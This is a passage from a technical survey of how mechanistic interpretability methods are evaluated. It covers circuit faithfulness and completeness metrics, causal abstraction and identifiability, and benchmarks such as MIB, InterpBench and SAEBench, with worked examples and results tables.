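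Lan and colleagues describe a simpler and common version of minimality, under which removing any one part must make the circuit less faithful:

$$F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C$$

Here $F_D$ measures the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's on a dataset $D$. The circuit {A, B} fails this test because removing either A or B alone leaves the gap at 0. The circuits {A} and {B} both pass. The simpler rule therefore rejects the only complete circuit and accepts two that each miss half of what the model uses.

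The better rule depends on what the circuit is for. Someone looking for the smallest mechanism that can produce the behaviour needs only A, but someone who wants to stop the behaviour also has to know about B.

Completeness is hard to establish in a real model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets even if each head counts only once, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They found no large gaps with random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the largest gap by building up $K$ one node at a time, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. They acknowledged that the circuit therefore failed the hardest test. Every node passed the minimality test, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's score.

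They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the score of the right name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was more faithful. But tests on random subsets showed that it left out more of the mechanism, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete circuit.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post, argues more generally that all three criteria sound reasonable in words but their formulas can give counter-intuitive results. For example, the faithfulness measure $F$ is an average over prompts, so a circuit that scores far too high on half of them and far too low on the other half can have a gap of zero.

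### How published circuits held up in 2024

Two papers from 2024 tested circuits that researchers had already published. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- the size of the pieces, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
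- the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, random noise or an activation from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the right signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Then they rescored the circuit for indirect object identification. Ablating edges rather than nodes raised its score substantially. When they also distinguished between token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is worrying because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular positions, so this test fits their hypothesis best. The score fell when they replaced activations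 with those from another prompt instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position.

The score even depends on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores for the same circuit. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, with the middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points.

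No single ablation works everywhere. Miller and colleagues showed why, using a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge in the transformer carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. If a researcher sets this edge to zero, the transformer loses the position and its output is wrong, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. If the researcher instead replaces the edge's activation with one from another input of the same length, nothing changes, so by this test the edge doesn't belong.

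Both answers are right, but which one applies depends on whether the task includes working out the position. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to miss parts of the "true" circuit in this model. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead of a single score. Their strictest tests were:

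- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the score significantly more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse. The induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, passed independence and minimality. A circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for indirect object identification and the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year passed none of the tests. Shi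 and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the year-completion circuit without making them much less faithful.

Still, knocking out any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues' minimality test also removes one edge at a time, so it would reject a circuit like {A, B}. GPT-2 small has backup heads, and some of the edges that looked unnecessary may have been backups too. Passing the equivalence or independence test isn't conclusive either, because a circuit passes if the test fails to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

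### What later work has improved

Miller, Shi and their colleagues tested circuits from 2022 and 2023 that came from small models, so their results don't describe the best circuits available now. Some later work has addressed particular weaknesses. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes circuits that can include an edge at one token position and leave it out at another. Earlier automatic methods often included an edge at all positions or none. Distinguishing between positions can give a smaller circuit with the same faithfulness, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that positions affect the score.

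Gao and colleagues found that their weight-sparse models still did a task when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, but performed far worse when only the circuit was ablated. They averaged activations over Python code in general rather than over the prompts for one task, so a circuit couldn't rely on the averages for information common to all of those prompts. At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

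The best evidence for one of these circuits is a successful prediction of how the full model would fail, rather than a faithfulness score. Gao and colleagues studied how a model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They concluded that it averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If so, a longer list should lower the average and cause the model to miss the nesting. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Wang and colleagues had made a similar prediction in 2022. Their circuit finds the name that appears twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. The share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this example without the circuit.

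Scores still depend on the metric and the type of corruption, as Lan and colleagues warned in 2026. Even when a benchmark fixes both, researchers have to decide whether those choices suit their question.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows where in a network a computation happens. To explain that computation, researchers also need an algorithm and a mapping that connects the algorithm's variables to the network. Under Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, such an explanation is correct, roughly, when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

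Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. One algorithm computes $P$ = ($A$ or $B$) and $Q$ = not ($A$ and $B$), then outputs 1 if both $P$ and $Q$ are 1. A mapping $\tau$ says which neurons hold $P$ and $Q$, and which activations count as 0 or 1. The mapping is consistent if it doesn't matter whether one applies it before or after a step of the computation:

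$$\tau_j\big(N(h)\big) = A_j\big(\tau(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation of the neurons that feed into variable $j$, $N$ is what the network computes from them, and $A_j$ is the algorithm's rule for variable $j$.

To test the explanation causally, a researcher swaps activations between inputs. On (0, 0) the algorithm has $P$ = 0 and $Q$ = 1, and on (1, 1) it has $P$ = 1 and $Q$ = 0. The researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but gives the neurons for $P$ the activations they had on (1, 1). Both $P$ and $Q$ should now be 1, so the network should output 1, even though the correct answer for both original inputs is 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

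The swap can also rule out a mapping to a different algorithm, which computes two variables, ($A$ and not $B$) and ($B$ and not $A$), and outputs 1 if either is 1. Both variables are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), so swapping their values between these inputs should not change the output. If the output changes to 1, the swapped neurons don't hold either variable under that mapping. The network might still implement this algorithm in other neurons, under another mapping.

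### Counting the valid explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. To look for competing explanations, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

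They first looked for circuits, as Wang and colleagues had. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Then they looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from the two XOR algorithms described above and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm. A perfect IIA therefore couldn't establish which algorithm this tiny network uses or where in the network it is.

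Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

The count of 85 circuits overstates the problem. A circuit qualifies if it gives the right answers, so a small circuit and a larger one that contains it can both count. This tests faithfulness but not Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. In the example with A and B, the test would accept {A}, {B} and {A, B}, while completeness would leave only {A, B}. Applying all three criteria would probably shorten the list, though it wouldn't explain the 159 mappings, which had already passed a causal test.

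Small networks might also be unusual, since a large model has to learn many tasks at once and may have less room for spare mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this in networks trained on several logic gates, which had fewer explanations each, though the decline wasn't statistically significant beyond four gates. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would. That seems fair, though nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model to settle the question.

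### The dispute over group operations

The group-operations dispute shows another reason two explanations can conflict. The network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, of the 120 possible for five objects, and has to output $ab$, the result of doing $b$ and then $a$.

Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks in 2023 with representation theory, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In their account, the network scores each possible answer $c$ by

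$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, for which this sum is as large as possible.

Stander and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2024 and pointed out the conflict. In their account, the network sorts rearrangements into cosets, which are blocks of equal size. One coset consists of the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 3. If $b$ moves an object from place 1 to place 2, and $a$ moves an object from place 2 to place 3, then $ab$ must be in this coset, which rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers. Combining enough facts of this kind leaves only one answer.

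These accounts are easy to confuse. One can write a rearrangement of five objects as a 5×5 table that has, for example, a 1 in row 3, column 2 if the rearrangement moves the object in place 2 to place 3, and a 0 there otherwise. These tables are matrices that multiply in the way Chughtai and colleagues' account requires. But each entry is also 1 exactly when the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, so finding these numbers in a network's activations is evidence for both accounts.

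Wu and colleagues later found structure in the networks that neither explanation had included. They combined it with parts of both and turned this fuller explanation into proofs of accuracy. The test is strict because any gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee, but such proofs are hard to produce, and so far they have produced them only for networks with one hidden layer.

The dispute therefore differs from the problem Méloux and colleagues found. A stricter test showed that the two accounts of group operations were incomplete, whereas the 159 XOR mappings all scored perfectly on the test meant to choose between them. Lan and colleagues use the dispute to argue for a system of auditing.

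### Mappings without limits

Some of this freedom comes from the mapping. Researchers usually require it to be linear, so that each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a direction or subspace in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this restriction. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without it, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for indirect object identification, though these models can't do the task.

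The reason is similar to the problem with complex probes. If the activations contain enough information to identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can compute all the algorithm's variables from that information. When the researcher changes a variable, the mapping can set the activations to whatever values make the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. The match then reflects the power of the mapping and provides little evidence about how the network works.

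Lan and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing an explanation must also examine the assumptions that make it meaningful. Linearity is the obvious assumption to add, but it needs its own evidence. One direction per variable isn't always enough, since some models represent weekdays in a circle. As with SAEs, a practical safeguard is to repeat the test on a network with random weights, which should score lower.

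### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their results, including that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful for predicting or controlling a model. They cite a debate over distributed alignment search, a method that finds mappings by training them. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that changing activations with this method can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in part that the explanation still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. This is a good reply for someone who only wants control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

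Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different algorithm for having one extra node, and because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They think stricter forms of causal abstraction are more promising. These would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also recommend a framework based on neuroscience, in which an explanation becomes more credible by passing different kinds of test.

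Some behaviours may also have no unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. For circuits, the comparison holds only if no intervention can distinguish the explanations. It fails for {A} and {B}, because {A} predicts that removing A will stop the behaviour, and {B} predicts that it won't. Removing A or B alone doesn't stop the behaviour, so both explanations are wrong.

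## Common benchmarks for comparing methods

Readers can't tell which of two circuit-finding methods is better if each paper uses its own model, ablation and score. A benchmark fixes these choices for everyone. It has to supply four things:

- a task, such as finding the parts of GPT-2 small that complete a sentence with the right name
- a ground truth, meaning the correct answer, or something that can stand in for it
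- a metric, which turns the match between a method's answer and the reference into a number
- a baseline, which shows what a trivial method would score

The baseline is easy to overlook when judging a probe's accuracy. If 88% of the test texts aren't code, a probe that recognises Python code with 90% accuracy does only slightly better than always answering "not code".

Ground truth is the hardest part of a benchmark to supply, because nobody knows the true circuits of an ordinary language model. Some researchers therefore build networks that run an algorithm they chose. Others use naturally trained models and test behaviour instead, for example by checking whether a circuit on its own gives the same outputs as the whole model.

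### Models with planted answers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program written in the language RASP into a working transformer. RASP's operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes a feed-forward block, and an operation that collects information from other positions becomes an attention head.

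This compiler produced Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, which outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward block writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the text so far. For the text "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 numbers per token, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the 1 or 0, and one holds the proportion. Researchers can therefore check whether an interpretability method finds the right parts of this model.

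Compiled models are unlike trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues made some models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that components that were entirely zero before compression stay that way.

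Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to run known algorithms. Their benchmark contains 86 small models. One implements a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. The other 85 implement Tracr programs, 59 of which come from *TracrBench*, a collection written with the help of language models.

To plant an algorithm, Gupta and colleagues first assign each of its variables to particular attention heads or feed-forward blocks. During training they repeatedly pick a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, run the network on $b$, and give one component the activation it would have on $s$. The training loss includes two terms for these swaps:

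$$\text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$H$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, $V$ a variable in the algorithm, and $\Pi(V)$ the components assigned to it. The first term trains the network to respond to a swap as the algorithm does. The second trains it to keep giving $y_b$, the right answer for $b$, when $U$, a component with no assigned variable, is swapped. An earlier training method had only the first term, and networks trained with it could pass every swap test while unassigned components still affected the output.

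Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits in 16 of these models, scoring each method by how well it ranked the true edges above the others. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches parts of the network off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based method is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the test doesn't establish this, because 16 models may be too few to reveal a real difference.

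Planted circuits may be unrepresentative of those in ordinary trained models. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their models are distributed much like those of ordinary ones, and that ACDC's behavior on their models is closer to its behavior on ordinary models than its behavior on compiled models is. They acknowledge that their models are tiny and that each does only one task. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in that a method that can't find accurate circuits here won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

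This reply depends on planted models being easier in every way that matters, and one of Gupta and colleagues' findings casts doubt on that. The gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap test on the validation data. The small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods could still work on ordinary models.

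Even when researchers plant a circuit in a model as ground truth, tests of that circuit can give different results depending on the type of ablation. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with averages, but some components outside it also did when they set activations to zero. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

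### Circuits in MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the broadest attempt so far to compare methods on naturally trained models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented it at ICML in *MIB* (2025). The paper's 23 authors come mostly from universities and include Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, and two of InterpBench's creators.

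Both tracks use four tasks. Indirect object identification and two-digit arithmetic were chosen because researchers have studied them extensively. Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset were added because they are less studied. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model with a planted circuit.

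Every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the activations for patching. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name in the sentence with a random one, the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for the right name over a random name.

A circuit in MIB is a set of nodes, usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the edges between them. Its faithfulness is

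$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves like the whole model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some look for components that help the model give the right answer, and others for everything that affects the answer, including components that make it worse. MIB has a metric for each. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

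$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

Higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Averaging over circuit sizes rewards methods that need few edges and avoids the need to choose a cut-off.

The two metrics can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method's faithfulness rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 20% of the edges, then stays at 1. Its CPR is 0.9 and its CMD is 0.1. A second method first adds the edges that favour the right answer. Its faithfulness climbs to 2 at 20% of the edges, stays there until 80%, and falls back to 1 as it adds the remaining edges. This method has a better CPR (1.7) but a much worse CMD (0.8).

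Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. This gives the smallest circuits very little weight. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.014, which is nearly perfect. People have the best chance of understanding small circuits, so a low CMD doesn't guarantee a circuit that anyone can understand.

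The table gives some of the results. The score for the planted circuit is roughly the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one, so higher is better and random guessing gives about 0.5. The other columns show CMD, for which lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
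| Activation patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Patching every edge requires a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes. The estimate is poor when the output doesn't change linearly, so the version with integrated gradients takes several steps between the two inputs. The variant that takes these steps on the model's inputs scored best on average on both metrics. Methods that choose whole nodes did badly, probably because including a node counts all its outgoing edges toward the circuit's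 size. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening, usually beat random edges but not attribution patching.

Surprisingly, exact patching often performed worse than the methods that approximate it. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. For instance, two interchangeable parts both look unimportant when tested one at a time.

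Exact patching also did worse than random edges on the planted circuit, but best of all the methods for names in GPT-2 small. This shows that a method can fail on a planted circuit and still find parts that reproduce an ordinary model's behaviour. It doesn't refute Gupta and colleagues' worst-case argument, because the two scores measure different things.

### Causal variables in MIB

The second track tests whether a method can find a variable of a proposed algorithm in the model's activations. It builds on the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger, one of the track's lead authors, helped develop.

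For addition, the proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens digits. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, while for 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32. A researcher who thinks two directions in the residual stream hold the carry can test this by setting them to their values from 30 + 47 while the model processes 17 + 25. If the researcher is right, the model should also answer 32. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. Indirect object identification has a separate measure based on logits.

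Mueller and colleagues call what counts as a feature "hotly debated", and they let entrants choose their own definition. Each entrant submits a function that transforms an activation vector, a second function that reverses the transformation, and a list of the transformed dimensions that hold the variable. Neurons, directions, SAE latents and non-linear features all fit this format.

The track also includes RAVEL, an older dataset about cities. To do well on it, a method might have to make the model place Paris in Asia without changing its answer about the language people speak there. These are some of the results for Gemma-2, as percentages averaged over the model's layers:

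| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (colours) | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer (science) | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually did best, as expected, because it learns its directions from the algorithm's own answers. Neurons, principal components and SAE latents were fixed in advance, and Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the useful ones. "Neuron" here means any single number in a vector, including one in the residual stream.

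SAE latents were generally no better than neurons, and often worse. This is a poor result for SAEs, because researchers developed them to find something better than the axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary in principle. There were small exceptions, such as the scores for continents in the best single layer, which were 72% for SAE latents and 71% for neurons.

But the result covers only variables that researchers had already named, and SAEs are meant mainly for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues rightly conclude only that their results challenge the usefulness of SAEs for finding "known causal variables". They also used publicly available SAEs, so newer ones might do better.

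The results for the carry are harder to interpret. Every method performed at chance on Gemma-2, and the best reached only 54% on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly. With no ground truth, a low score could mean that the method failed or that the proposed algorithm was wrong.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP used MIB for its 2025 shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, eight for circuits and two for causal variables.

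The strongest circuit entry on CPR, from Philipp Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. On indirect object identification, it scored 2.43 in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline, and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63 for the best baseline. The gain on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 was small, from 1.16 to 1.19.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had the strongest entry on CMD. Because an edge may seem to help the right answer on some examples and hurt it on others, they repeatedly resampled the training data and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. They also controlled the share of helpful edges in the circuit and chose the final set by solving an optimisation problem. A third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output rather than single edges.

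Arad and colleagues write that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, but their own results don't fully support this. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, the path method had a CMD of 0.57, while the best baseline had 0.01. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' method scored 0.45, far worse than the best baseline's 0.09. On several other tasks, the baselines scored 0.03 or below, which left little room for improvement. The results better support Arad and colleagues' other conclusion, that there was no clear winner and the best method depends on the metric. They also didn't compare running times, so a method with a slightly better score may take much longer to run.

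Gains were larger for causal variables. Lea Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear functions to DAS training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler of their two methods raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, for its country from 58% to 70%, and for its language from 63% to 72%, but it didn't improve the result for the carry.

These gains may come from the mapping rather than the model, given Denis Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted mappings. Arad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more controls. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but a network with random weights would be a better test.

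### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Researchers long compared SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. A useless SAE could score perfectly on this measure. If its dictionary had a separate latent for every possible activation, it would reconstruct each one exactly with a single active latent, but it would explain nothing about the model.

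Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore combined eight measures:

- Loss recovered: how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations.
- Automated interpretability: whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active.
- Sparse probing: how well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept, such as a person's profession.
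- Absorption: how often a latent misses cases because a more specific latent has taken them over.
- RAVEL: whether changing latents changes one fact about a city and leaves the others alone.
- Unlearning: whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal: whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on, for example, gender when it should identify professions.
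- Targeted probe perturbation: whether removing the latents for one concept damages the probe for that concept alone.

The first measure is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H_0$ the error when the activations are set to zero, and $H^*$ the error with the SAE's reconstruction. If these are 2.5, 10 and 2.8, the SAE recovers 96% of the loss.

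Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The Matryoshka design, which learns both broad and specific concepts at several levels, scored best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of some rivals, so judging by reconstruction alone would have led to the wrong choice of design for many purposes. For most other designs, a larger dictionary improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but made absorption worse and concepts harder to separate.

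These rankings may not hold for every model. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing spurious correlations appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

All the SAEs beat a simple baseline on sparse probing, a probe that reads the same number of raw values from the residual stream and scores 0.65. This result is compatible with MIB's finding that neurons did at least as well as SAE latents. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few units are correlated with a concept, whereas MIB tests whether changing a selected set of units changes the output correctly. If a concept is spread over many neurons, neurons would do badly on the first test but could do well on the second. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs lost to baselines on several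 of SAEBench's other tasks, which they kept to cover a wider range of uses.

SAEs did worse on steering, which *AxBench* (2025) measures by testing whether a method can make a model's output express a chosen concept. Its subtitle states the main finding, that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". *AxBench* gets examples of text with and without a concept by prompting a language model to answer an instruction while including the concept, even if the result isn't fully coherent, and by separately prompting for an ordinary answer.

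Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the original result. When they used labelled data to choose the latents and describe what each one does, SAEs performed nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small set of extra weights. The original result may therefore have partly reflected a poor choice of latents rather than a lack of useful ones. But SAEs were attractive largely because they need no labels. If an SAE needs labels to be competitive, the fair comparison is with other methods that use them, such as LoRA, which the SAE did not quite match.

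In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to distinguish improvements in SAE design. This seems right for sparse probing, which Karvonen and colleagues found barely separated the designs, but too strong for absorption and spurious correlations, where they found that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) fully audits SAEBench's measures, treating them as proxies for how well latents match meaningful features.

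Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead generate large sets of artificial activations from known features, some of which occur together or form hierarchies. Like Gupta and colleagues, they present this as a minimum test. Every feature in the data is a direction by construction, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Their argument is stronger than the similar one for InterpBench because they reproduced several problems that SAEs are known to have on language models, including good reconstruction by SAEs with poor latents.

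### Whether a shared score creates agreement

Each benchmark has to define a feature or circuit before it can score anything.

| Benchmark | What counts as a feature or circuit | What the score compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Components that run a known program | The program |
| InterpBench | Heads and feed-forward blocks assigned to a known algorithm | The assignment used in training |
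| MIB, circuits | A graph of heads, feed-forward blocks and edges | The full model's outputs |
| MIB, causal variables | A set of dimensions after a reversible transformation | The outputs of a proposed algorithm |
| SAEBench | An SAE latent | Labelled concepts and the model's predictions |
| AxBench | Anything that steers the output | The requested concept |
| SynthSAEBench | A direction | The directions that generated the data |

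A researcher who rejects a benchmark's definition has little reason to accept its ranking of methods. Someone who thinks a model's circular representation of the weekdays is a single feature would say that SynthSAEBench omits an important kind of feature. MIB's circuits don't distinguish between token positions, although Wang and colleagues' circuit did, and Miller and colleagues found that positions affect the score.

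Mueller and colleagues openly describe a benchmark as a claim about what matters in a field. Theirs is that researchers should locate mechanisms precisely and confirm them by intervention, which rules out explanations based on correlation alone. They tried to assume as little as possible beyond that, so they split faithfulness into two metrics instead of picking one and let entrants to the second track propose any kind of feature.

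A benchmark can still help people agree on narrower claims. Two people who define circuits differently can both accept that, by MIB's definition, attribution patching with integrated gradients finds better circuits than information flow routes does. They can also rule out differences in the prompts, the ablation or the metric as the cause. This is progress since 2024, when Miller and colleagues found no two papers that had made the same choices.

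Methods also have different aims, so a single ranking could mislead people even if they agreed on definitions. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to merge their eight measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The drawback is that researchers can claim almost any new SAE is the best at something.

### Gaming the scores

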